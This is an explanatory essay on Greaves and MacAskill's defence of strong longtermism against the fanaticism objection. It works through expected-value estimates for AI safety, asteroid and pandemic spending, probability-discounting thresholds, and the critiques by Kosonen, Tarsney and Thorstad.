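# Greaves and MacAskill's reply to the fanaticism objection to strong longtermism

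## The case for strong longtermism and the objection to it

Strong longtermism is the moral view that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the far future. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend it in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They argue that a vast number of people may live after the present generation, so an action that slightly improves the odds of a good future may do more good, on average, than anything that helps people now. An obvious objection is that this reasoning gives up near-certain help to real people for a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always ranks the tiny probability above the near-certain help once the possible benefit is large enough.

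*The Case for Strong Longtermism* has gone through three versions. In the first, published by Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in September 2019, Greaves and MacAskill built the argument around an imaginary philanthropist, Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to improve the world as much as she can. They claimed that strong longtermism holds in a wide class of decisions. Their June 2021 revision narrowed the claim to the most important decisions facing people today, and began with the case of a whole society choosing how to spend its money. That change matters for the fanaticism objection because a society spending a billion dollars has a far better chance of success than a donor spending $10,000. The third version is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), an open-access collection from Oxford University Press. David Thorstad, one of the three editors,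 is also a critic of the argument.

### What the argument claims

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that saves ten people on heads and nobody on tails has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five people for certain.

Greaves and MacAskill separate a claim about which options are better from a claim about what we ought to do. The fanaticism objection applies first to the claim about which options are better. That claim is that, in the most important decisions of our time, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins a surprisingly long time from now, say a hundred years, and "good" is judged on the information available when someone decides.

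To quantify the case for strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill make several assumptions, including ranking options by expected value and measuring value by total welfare. They later argue that the case still holds under plausible departures from either of these, but they say from the start that one assumption, about how to treat very small probabilities, "may be essential".

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their standard for near-future benefits. Bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough ceiling on what money can do in the near term, while admitting that some more speculative project might do better. To make their case, they then need only one way of spending money whose far-future benefits are many times larger than that.

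### The size of the future

How much such a project is worth depends on how many people will live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill start from six scenarios by the researcher Toby Newberry, who estimates the number in each by multiplying a length of time by the number of lives per century. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives a century, there will be 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future people. If biological humans fill the Milky Way, the number is 10^36, and if conscious digital minds do, it is 10^45.

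When possible future populations differ this much in size, the largest ones dominate the average. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 0.01% credence in biological settlement of the Milky Way is enough to add 10^32 lives to it. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10^24, and they use 10^24 as their main estimate.

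Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that if 10^24 were their only estimate of expected future lives, the case for strong longtermism would be "driven purely by tiny credences in highly ...". So they add a low estimate of 10^18, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity settles the solar system and zero credence in anything larger, and a restricted estimate of 10^14, which gives zero credence to both space settlement and digital minds. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, written for the institute, derives the restricted estimate differently, from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion lives a century.

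Tiny probabilities can thus enter the argument through both the count of future people and the chance that a given project succeeds. The restricted estimate removes them from the count.

### Lives per hundred dollars

Greaves and MacAskill's strongest example is artificial intelligence. They worry that an AI system far more capable than people might take control of civilisation, or that an authoritarian government might use such a system to entrench its rule permanently. Either outcome could last as long as civilisation does, so they expect the effect of preventing it not to fade with time.

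The calculation begins with the chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction. Expert judgment tended to put this at 1–10%, and the median answer in a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. Greaves and MacAskill go well below that and assume 0.1% over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, so the billion dollars lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. (The 2019 paper used the same 0.001%, but simply supposed it.)

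A hundred dollars is one ten-millionth of a billion dollars. If the reduction in risk is proportional to spending, $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. Multiplying that by the number of future people gives a benefit worth a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted one. The benefit may not be additional lives, because a future under a hostile AI might be just as populous. In that case, the gain would be that future people have better lives.

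Greaves and MacAskill make the same calculation for asteroids and pandemics:

| $100 spent on | Main estimate (10^24) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Spaceguard asteroid survey (past spending) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
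| Bednets (near-future lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The asteroid figures have the firmest basis. NASA began its Spaceguard Survey in 1996, and by 2012, for $71 million, it had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the impact of an asteroid over ten kilometres wide would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that forewarning would cut that chance by a twentieth. But the cheap part of the detection work is already done. The remaining risk of such an impact in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million, and finding the last of these asteroids might cost $1.2 billion. Thornley estimates that this would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 300 billion. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the century and a deliberately cautious estimate that spending $250 billion on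 health systems would cut that risk by a hundredth, a reduction of about 1 in 2.2 million.

On the main and low estimates, every row beats bednets, though further asteroid work does so only about twelvefold on the low estimate. On the restricted estimate, only the AI row clearly beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000. Pandemic spending falls just short of bednets, and further asteroid work falls short by a factor of nearly a thousand. Spaceguard did twice as well as bednets, but it has already been funded.

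The case for the best-evidenced project depends on speculative estimates of future population. The case for AI safety does not, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on its cost-effectiveness. They calculate that it would fail too if there were 10^14 future people, the risk of AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and a billion dollars removed only 0.001% of that risk. Spending on AI safety would then save the equivalent of 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination of numbers unreasonable but grant that the matter is contentious, and Christian Tarsney and Thorstad have both questioned estimates of this kind.

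### The objection from fanaticism

Suppose that the numbers are right. It may still seem wrong to act on them, and the definition of fanaticism makes it possible to say why. Fanaticism is the principle that, for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, however small, some finite good is large enough that this probability of it is better than the sure thing. Writing *v* for the value of the sure good, *p* for the probability and *V* for the prize, the principle holds that for every *v* and every *p* there is a *V* for which the gamble is better. (EA Forum's *Fanaticism* entry, on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, uses the word more loosely, for the apparent problem with theories that rank options this way.)

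Anyone who ranks options by expected value and sets no upper limit on value must accept the principle. The gamble's expected value is *p* times *V*, which exceeds *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v* divided by *p*.

Greaves and MacAskill give an example with two options. One saves a thousand lives for sure. The other has a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a million trillion) lives and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the safe option. Its expected value would still be higher if the prize were just over a quadrillion lives, about a thousandth as many. They add the proviso that the value of lives saved must not be very non-linear. If each extra life counted for less than the one before, so that total value levelled off towards a ceiling, the gamble might have the lower expected value.

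Yet whoever takes the gamble will almost certainly let a thousand people die and achieve nothing. Many people who otherwise accept expected value reasoning balk at this, and it seems to them at least permissible to save the thousand. The principle covers any sure good, however large. If the sure option saved a billion people, a prize of more than 10^21 lives would make it better to let them die for the same one in a trillion chance. In a similar thought experiment, Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomical return.

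The real choice has the same structure, with less extreme numbers. Thornley's example is the billion dollars for AI safety, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money could help many people with near-certainty. At $4,000 a life, it would save 250,000 people. On the restricted estimate, the AI spending has an expected value of a billion lives, but there is a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that it prevents no catastrophe and those 250,000 people die.

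Greaves and MacAskill did not address the fanaticism objection in the 2019 version of the paper. The word "fanaticism" does not occur in it, and its list of rival decision theories leaves out any that would ignore very small probabilities. They did write that projects for the far future tend to offer "small probabilities of enormous welfare increases", and they repeated this almost unchanged at the start of the 2021 section on fanaticism. In 2019, though, they treated it as a point about risk aversion. They argued that someone who is risk-averse about how the world as a whole turns out has even more reason to guard against catastrophe, and that only someone who is risk-averse about the difference their own action makes would favour bednets. They thought that attitude was out of place in an altruist, and added that it would have to be extreme to change the verdict, because the best longtermist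 options are probably better by a factor of ten or more.

A large lead in expected value does not answer the fanaticism objection, though it is a fair answer to someone who wants a better return before taking a risk. People who reject fanaticism hold that, for some sure good and some small probability of a greater one, no gain is large enough to justify the gamble.

### The reply in outline

Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 reply has two parts, and the first is more theoretical. In it, they write that initial results suggest avoiding fanaticism "might come at too high a price". They rely on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who show that a theory that is not fanatical must be timid, meaning that at some point no increase in a prize makes up for a very slight fall in the chance of winning it. Thornley puts this more boldly, writing that perhaps we should be fanatical on balance.

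The other part of Greaves and MacAskill's reply, which they call "complementary", is that whatever one thinks of fanaticism in general, the probabilities in the case for longtermism might not be extreme enough to raise the problem, at least when a society acts. A 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe is larger than some of the risks that lead people to put on a seat belt. The thousand-lives example uses a chance of one in a trillion, which $100 of AI spending buys on Greaves and MacAskill's own figures. The full billion dollars buys a chance ten million times as great. They concede that it is less clear whether the probabilities are large enough when an individual donor acts.

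Either part of the reply could fail without the other. The argument that avoiding fanaticism has unwelcome consequences doesn't depend on facts about AI or asteroids, and if it succeeds, it defends strong longtermism for individual donors as well as governments. The complementary point doesn't require accepting fanaticism, but it is only as strong as the estimate that a billion dollars would avert one AI catastrophe in a hundred. Where intuitions about society's choices conflict with intuitions about very low probabilities, Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust the former, and they cite psychological research on how badly people handle such probabilities.

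Greaves and MacAskill conclude only "tentatively" that the fanaticism objection does not succeed. They regard a non-fanatical decision theory as "one of the most plausible ways" for their argument to fail, and they describe research on such theories as embryonic. In 2019 they thought the most serious objection was that the effects of our actions might wash out over time. In 2021 they instead listed the weakest points in the case as the cost-effectiveness numbers, our cluelessness about distant consequences, and the question of whether expected value is too fanatical a guide.

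## Are the probabilities too small to act on?

In a complementary reply, Greaves and MacAskill compare longtermist spending with road safety. Driving 500 miles, or cycling 35, carries about a one in a million risk of death. People wear seat belts and helmets to reduce that risk, and nobody thinks they are fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a lasting outcome about as bad. That probability is at least ten times the driver's risk, so if the driver's risk is not too small to act on, neither is the chance of averting a catastrophe.

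The seat belt comparison favors Greaves and MacAskill slightly more than they suggest. The chance of dying on the 500-mile trip is one in a million, but a seat belt does not prevent every death. In a footnote, they suppose that it cuts the risk by a third. The chance that a belt saves the driver's life on the trip is then about 1 in 3 million, so the billion dollars is about thirty times as likely to achieve its purpose as the belt is.

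Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar comparison earlier, in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (2018). He found it difficult to name a view that undermines the case for mainstream longtermist projects but not the case for wearing seat belts, voting or working on safer nuclear reactors. Longtermist projects, he wrote, "shelter within the herd of ordinary behaviors". But he thought it naive to conclude that preventing extinction should come before everything else even at odds of one in a quadrillion.

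### What a seat belt shows

Putting on a seat belt takes a couple of seconds, while the billion dollars could save about 250,000 people from malaria. So the comparison refutes anyone who gives a one in a million probability no weight, since that person would not spend even those seconds, but it doesn't refute someone who gives such probabilities some weight, though less than expected value does.

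People do pay to reduce small risks. Economists often value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety measures, which implies paying $10 to remove a one in a million risk of death. A government that did this for a hundred million people would spend $1 billion and could be almost sure of saving about a hundred lives, because the risks are largely independent. Spending on AI safety does not average out in this way because there is only one catastrophe to avert. Even with everyone's contributions combined, the chance of averting it is only 1 in 100,000.

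Ignoring small probabilities can also lead to different choices for a whole trip and for each mile of it. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, wearing a seat belt for one mile lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. Suppose a driver ignores every probability below one in a hundred million. If she decides one mile at a time, she will leave her belt off for each mile and eventually drive 500 miles without it, even though she thinks a belt is worthwhile on a 500-mile trip.

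The natural solution is to judge all the miles together and adopt a policy. Half a million miles of driving at the same rate carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which is well worth guarding against. But each use of a seat belt is then a small part of a policy against a fairly large risk, rather than an example of acting on a tiny probability. That weakens the comparison as Greaves and MacAskill use it, though it may help them elsewhere, because a donor's gift is also a small part of something larger.

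### Proposed thresholds

The most direct way to reject fanaticism is small-probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in response to a puzzle he had raised in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the standard form. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, yet three times out of four the player wins $4 or less. Bernoulli suggested ignoring the very long runs of tails.

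He did not say how improbable a run must be. Petra Kosonen's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), gives three later suggestions for the threshold. Two come from the eighteenth-century French thinkers Buffon and Condorcet, and the third comes from the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends discounting in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). The last column below shows how much AI safety spending would reach each threshold if the reduction in risk stayed proportional to spending.

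| | Threshold | Reason for it | Does $1 billion clear it? | Spending needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | No, short by a factor of 10 | $10 billion |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Extra chance of dying within a day at 47 rather than 37 | Yes, by a factor of 1.4 | $690 million |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10^-16) | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | Yes, by a factor of 20 billion | 5 cents |

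Monton's figure is approximate, since fifty tails in a row has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion and it takes a fifty-first to fall below his threshold. He also thinks the threshold is subjective within reason, with no single number binding everyone, though he would call a threshold of one half irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable.

The billion dollars of spending therefore meets the modern threshold easily and Condorcet's narrowly, but falls short of Buffon's. Someone who adopted Buffon's threshold to reject the spending would also have to ignore the one in a million risk of a 500-mile drive, which is far below both French thresholds. Buffon's own example has the same problem as the one-mile drive. A man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. He may be sensible not to worry about today, but he would be foolish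 to refuse a medicine that protected him all year on the grounds that each day's dose did so little.

### The individual donor

Greaves and MacAskill concede that their reply is weaker for individuals. They suppose that $10 billion can reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and that a philanthropist gives $10,000 of it. They calculate that she reduces the risk by one in ten billion, but the correct figure is one in a hundred billion, because her gift is a millionth of the total. One in ten billion would be correct for a $1 billion effort, the sum they use elsewhere, and Kosonen reaches it that way. The concession holds with either figure, because Greaves and MacAskill can find hardly any everyday decisions with such small odds to compare with the donor's. They suggest wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, but add that the tiny reduction in risk may not be why people do it.

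Dividing the total in proportion assumes that every dollar does equal good. That may be wrong, since a small gift might do nothing until enough others have given. Greaves and MacAskill think it more likely that returns diminish, because sensible funders take the best opportunities first. Early gifts would then do more than their proportional share.

How much the concession matters depends on the threshold. Giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 200,000 times Monton's threshold. But Kosonen calculates that $10,000 spent on asteroid detection lowers it by 1 in 33,000 trillion, which even Monton would treat as zero. The contrast between society and the individual changes the conclusion only for someone whose threshold lies between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion. That person would conclude that governments should act on AI risk and private donors should buy bednets.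 In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Andreas Schmidt and Barrett (2023) similarly suggest, on more general grounds, that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

Greaves and MacAskill would rather explain the contrast away by saying that intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable. Jacob Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, accepts that people are prone to biases about such probabilities. But he reports that his opposition to fanaticism grows stronger the more he reflects on it, which one would not expect if it were simply a bias.

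### Judging contributions together

Kosonen defends the individual donor without endorsing fanaticism. She argues that the far future would still matter most even if people should ignore tiny probabilities.

The far future would not matter most if existential catastrophes were too unlikely to consider. Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of one in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10. No plausible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude these. She adds that existential catastrophes might still count even if their chances were much lower, at least under tail discounting, a form of probability discounting in which we ignore only the very best and very worst possible outcomes. Extinction is probably at neither end, because there is an appreciable chance of a good future, and also of one so full of suffering that extinction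 would have been better.

Discounting might instead remove too many future people by discarding the scenarios with space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen calculates that the argument needs 25 billion people to live more than a century from now. A one in ten billion chance of averting catastrophe would then be worth as much as the 2.5 lives that a $10,000 gift saves through bednets. With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, humanity would have to last 265 years on average, which allows an extinction risk of up to 0.38% a year. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk over a century comes to about 0.18% a year.

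With those 25 billion people, AI safety does only as much good as bednets, which falls short of strong longtermism's claim that the far-future benefits are much larger. But if humanity lasts 87,000 years, an estimate based on natural risks alone, about 12 trillion people will live, and the gift is worth 1,200 lives. The calculation depends on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what money achieves, which Kosonen adopts.

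In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Greaves says the objection she considers strongest is that a donor is so unlikely to make a difference that they should ignore the possibility. Shivani, the imaginary philanthropist, has $10,000 to give. An AI catastrophe may happen whatever she does, it may not happen whatever she does, or her gift may determine whether it happens, with a probability of one in ten billion. If she ignores the last possibility, giving to AI safety is no better than doing nothing, while bednets save two or three people, so she should buy bednets.

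Kosonen replies by imagining an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth. Many defence systems could fire at it, at a small cost to each operator. Each system has only a tiny chance of stopping the asteroid, but if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. To avoid this, people who discount tiny probabilities must consider what they can achieve together. For AI risk, a billion dollars buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, which Kosonen regards as large enough to count. She concludes that the objection fails either way. If people should judge their contributions together, donors should not ignore AI risk. If they should not, discounting leads to disasters like the asteroid strike and is implausible.

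The asteroid story does show that a threshold applied to each person separately can defeat its own purpose. It is less clear that a donor may count other people's gifts as the driver counts her own miles. Monton also judges one person's repeated choices together, but he assumes that she can commit to a policy. Shivani controls only one hundred-thousandth of the billion dollars, whereas the driver controls all 500 miles. Shivani could agree that donors as a group should fund AI safety and still doubt that she should give if the others won't.

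Kosonen mentions several ways to connect the group's reasons to the individual's. A gift may be one of the causes of a success even if the success would have happened without it. Shivani's choice may also be evidence of what people like her will choose, which is what counts according to evidential decision theory. Kosonen leaves some problems open, including who belongs to the group and why a donor's decision should depend on choices facing strangers far away.

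Judging choices together does not justify acting on every tiny probability. If a vast number of people each pay Pascal's mugger, they are no more likely to be rewarded than one person would be, because either he has magical powers or he does not. AI safety spending is different, provided that more money raises the chance of success.

### How the world goes and the difference one makes

The probability that Shivani's gift makes the difference is one in ten billion, but the probability of a catastrophe is much higher. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% if she keeps her money and 0.09999999% if she gives it away. Spending the full billion dollars would lower the chance from 0.1% to 0.099%. All of these probabilities exceed even Buffon's threshold. So someone who discounts improbable outcomes for the world would still count the reduction in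 full, whether the money is Shivani's or society's, provided that she treats the catastrophe as one outcome and doesn't divide it up by the hour at which it might happen.

Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper already distinguished caring how the world turns out from caring about the difference one makes oneself. They develop the distinction with Teruji Thomas and Andreas Mogensen in work that became *On the desire to make a difference*. The two attitudes can favour different choices under uncertainty, which Greaves and MacAskill illustrate with people who dislike unknown odds. Suppose a woman will win $100 if a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls is red. She can add a bet on black, either on the same draw or on a draw from a second urn that she knows is half black. If she considers only the new bet, she prefers the second urn because she knows the odds. But if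 she bets on black from the first urn, she is certain to win one of the two bets, so her overall position has no uncertainty.

They think an altruist should take the overall view. That seems right for someone who aims to benefit other people, since a person saved from catastrophe has no reason to care whose donation did it. The overall view also answers the objection Kosonen found strongest, without requiring Shivani to count anyone else's gifts as her own.

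But the overall view allows gambles that discounting was supposed to exclude. Kosonen repeats a story in which a stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says that the brewery that makes a certain ale is also developing the vaccine and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. The story is almost certainly false, but extinction already has an appreciable probability, and buying the pint lowers it by some minute amount. Someone who looks only at the overall chance of extinction cannot dismiss that reduction for being small. She might still find a better use for the £2, but she has to compare the options, which people who reject fanaticism hoped to avoid.

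### The size of the risk and the effect of money

The figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from multiplying two numbers, the 0.1% risk and the 1% share of it that a billion dollars is supposed to remove. The evidence for the two numbers is very different.

The 0.1% estimate of the risk still looks low compared with expert opinion. The 2018 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 5%, and economists were still using 5% as the experts' median in 2025. Ord's figure is 10%. These are judgments about something that has never happened, and Greaves and MacAskill warn that people who choose to work on existential risk may be inclined to rate it highly, though they think this applies much less to AI researchers in general. Even so, the experts would have to be overestimating the risk more than fiftyfold for 0.1% to be too high. If the risk is 5% and the other estimate is right, the billion dollars has a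 1 in 2,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is also above Buffon's threshold.

Surveys about the size of the risk, though, say nothing about whether money reduces it. The 1% is Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate, and no survey or experiment stands behind it. The probability falls in step with it:

| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
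| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20 million |

If a billion dollars removes only 0.01% of the risk, the spending fails Condorcet's test even if the risk is 5%. If it removes 0.0001%, the spending is less likely to succeed than a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, and the comparison with road safety no longer supports it. Monton's threshold is so low that every entry passes. A high risk also doesn't make it more likely that the spending would remove 1% of that risk. If AI systems are dangerous because the technical problem is very hard, that difficulty raises the risk but also lowers the share of it that a billion dollars can remove.

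Greaves and MacAskill do give an indirect reason for optimism, which is that hardly anyone was working on AI risk. In 2021 they wrote that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, that it spent under $30 million a year on it, and that the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. A billion dollars was more than thirty years of that spending, so it could have paid for a lot of work that nobody had tried. They call this neglect crucial to their argument, and say they are not sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) likewise describe the standard case as one about the present marginal value of reducing a few risks.

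That margin may soon change. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a magazine conversation between two veterans of Bay Area philanthropy, starts from the expectation that hundreds of billions of dollars of AI wealth will soon be available to give away, more than anyone can currently absorb. That money is for philanthropy of every kind, and it is unknown how much will go to AI safety. A large increase in safety funding would strengthen the reply to the societal version of the fanaticism objection, because society's total chance of averting a catastrophe would rise. The individual version is different. If returns diminish, each further $10,000 would buy a smaller chance, and a donor who already doubted that a one-in-ten-billion chance was worth acting on would have more reason to doubt that a smaller one was.

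## Do the estimates hold up? Tarsney, Thorstad and Mogensen

The seat belt comparison is only about the chance that an action averts a catastrophe. The action's expected value can also depend on a small chance that the future it saves will be vast. Greaves and MacAskill guard against this with their restricted estimate of 10^14 people, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

But the restricted estimate assumes ten billion lives a century for ten thousand centuries. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it could expect to survive only four more centuries. Leaving out space settlement therefore makes the argument depend on how long humanity survives on Earth. Tarsney and Thorstad have both modelled this.

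### Tarsney's two models

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether the far future is so hard to predict that its size doesn't matter. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by an amount he calls *p*.

Tarsney chooses a very low value for *p*, the amount by which a million dollars raises humanity's chance of survival. He supposes that humanity could raise that chance by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that labour, so he sets *p* at 2 × 10^-14, or 1 in 50 trillion. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a million dollars lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000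 times Tarsney's figure.

Even a successful intervention may not make a difference forever. Humanity might survive the millennium and then die out in a later disaster, or, if it had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events, because after one of them the world is the same whether or not the intervention succeeded. If the expected number of such events per year, *r*, is constant, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(-*rt*).

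In his steady-state model, humanity stays in the solar system and produces the same value every year, equal to six billion years of healthy life. The expected benefit is roughly *p* times that yearly value, divided by *r*. Reducing existential risk beats public health only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or about one event every 80 million years. In his cubic growth model, humanity starts to settle space in a thousand years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time, and each supports 300 million people. In this model, *r* only has to be below 0.000135, or about 1.3% a century.

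The table shows how many times as much good the million dollars does when spent on existential risk instead of public health.

| Nullifying events (*r*) | Steady state | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

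The steady-state figures look bad for longtermism mainly because *p* is so low. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what money achieves would make each figure 500,000 times as high. At one event in a million years, which roughly matches the restricted estimate, 0.012 would become 6,000, close to the 4,000-fold advantage over bednets that they calculate. So for an Earth-bound future that lasts about a million years, their disagreement with Tarsney is almost entirely about how much a dollar reduces the risk, which is the number with the least evidence.

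### Small credences that carry the case

Nobody knows *r*, so Tarsney also tries spreading credence over several values. He looks for credences so low that anything lower would be overconfident. He gives space settlement a probability of 1 in 1,000 and, if it happens, a probability of 1 in 1,000 to *r* being one in a million or less. The chance of both is one in a million, yet that is enough to make work on existential risk 47 times as good as public health.

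He then adds a one in a million chance, given space settlement, that our descendants surround stars with computers that each run 10^25 happy simulated lives at a time. The probability of settlement, stability and simulated minds together is one in a trillion. Including this scenario raises the advantage over public health to about 160 billion, and nearly all the expected value now comes from it. The million dollars still has only a 1 in 50 trillion chance of making a difference.

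Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives the difficulty of prediction if we maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends very heavily on those probabilities. He thinks the advantage over near-term spending could rest on assumptions with a joint probability of 10^-18 or less, which is below even Monton's threshold for ignoring a possibility. Someone more optimistic might think the million dollars lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million, and that settlement, stability and huge populations are each more likely than not. That person would favour public health only if they ignored probabilities of perhaps 10^-8 or more. Tarsney warns against taking either number too literally. Estimates can also differ widely. One reviewer of his paper suggested a probability of 10^-1000 for the simulated minds, which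 Tarsney considered overconfident.

On Tarsney's cautious credences, a stable galaxy of simulated minds is an unlikely outcome for the world, so someone who ignores unlikely outcomes would leave it out no matter who was paying. Considering how the whole world goes, rather than the difference one makes, does not change this. It does help the individual donor in the case of AI catastrophe, because such a catastrophe is fairly likely whatever she does. Someone who ignores unlikely outcomes can therefore accept the case for longtermism only if it works for a smaller future.

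### Thorstad's constant-risk result

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model by Ord, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value *v* and every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*) for this century, plus *v*(1 − *r*)² for the next, and so on, which adds up to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is therefore worth as much as four surviving centuries if the risk is 20%, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

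If we cut this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* and leave later risks as they are, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, or *v*/*r* in total. The expected gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk means more extinction to prevent but less future to save. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. If we cut the risk by a fixed amount *a*, the gain is *a* times *v*/*r*, so the same cut is less valuable when the risk is higher. This is awkward for longtermists who argue that existential risk is both very high and astronomically important to reduce.

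This formula can be applied to the AI example, though neither Thorstad nor Greaves and MacAskill do so. Suppose a century contains 10^10 lives, the risk is 20%, and $1 billion lowers it by 1 in 100,000. The gain is 0.00001 × 10^10 ÷ 0.2, or 500,000 lives. That is 0.05 lives per $100, only twice the figure for bednets, whereas the restricted estimate gave 100 lives per $100.

The example is harsher than it looks, because it combines a high overall risk with a low risk from AI. The 1 in 100,000 comes from removing 1% of a 0.1% risk, so AI would account for only one two-hundredth of the total risk. Ord puts the overall risk at 1 in 6 and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. Removing 1% of that AI risk would gain six lives per $100. The next table shows the same calculation for several combinations, always assuming that $1 billion removes 1% of the AI risk.

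| Overall risk per century | AI risk this century | Lives per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, constant | 0.1% | 0.05 | 2 times |
| 1 in 6, constant | 10% | 6 | 240 times |
| 0.1%, constant | 0.1% | 10 | 400 times |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 0.1% | 80 | 3,200 times |

On Ord's figures, AI safety still looks like an excellent use of money even if the risk never falls. But strong longtermism also requires that the best options do much more good in the far future than in the near future. With a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, a sixth of the benefit comes this century, so the far future gains only five times as much as the near future. This century's share alone is one life per $100, or forty times what bednets achieve. Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive today may justify some work on existential risk, and says his argument does little to challenge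 it.

Thorstad tries several ways to make the future more valuable. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, so that the hundredth is worth 100² times as much as this one, and the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever, which seems far beyond anyone's power, is worth five-ninths of a century.

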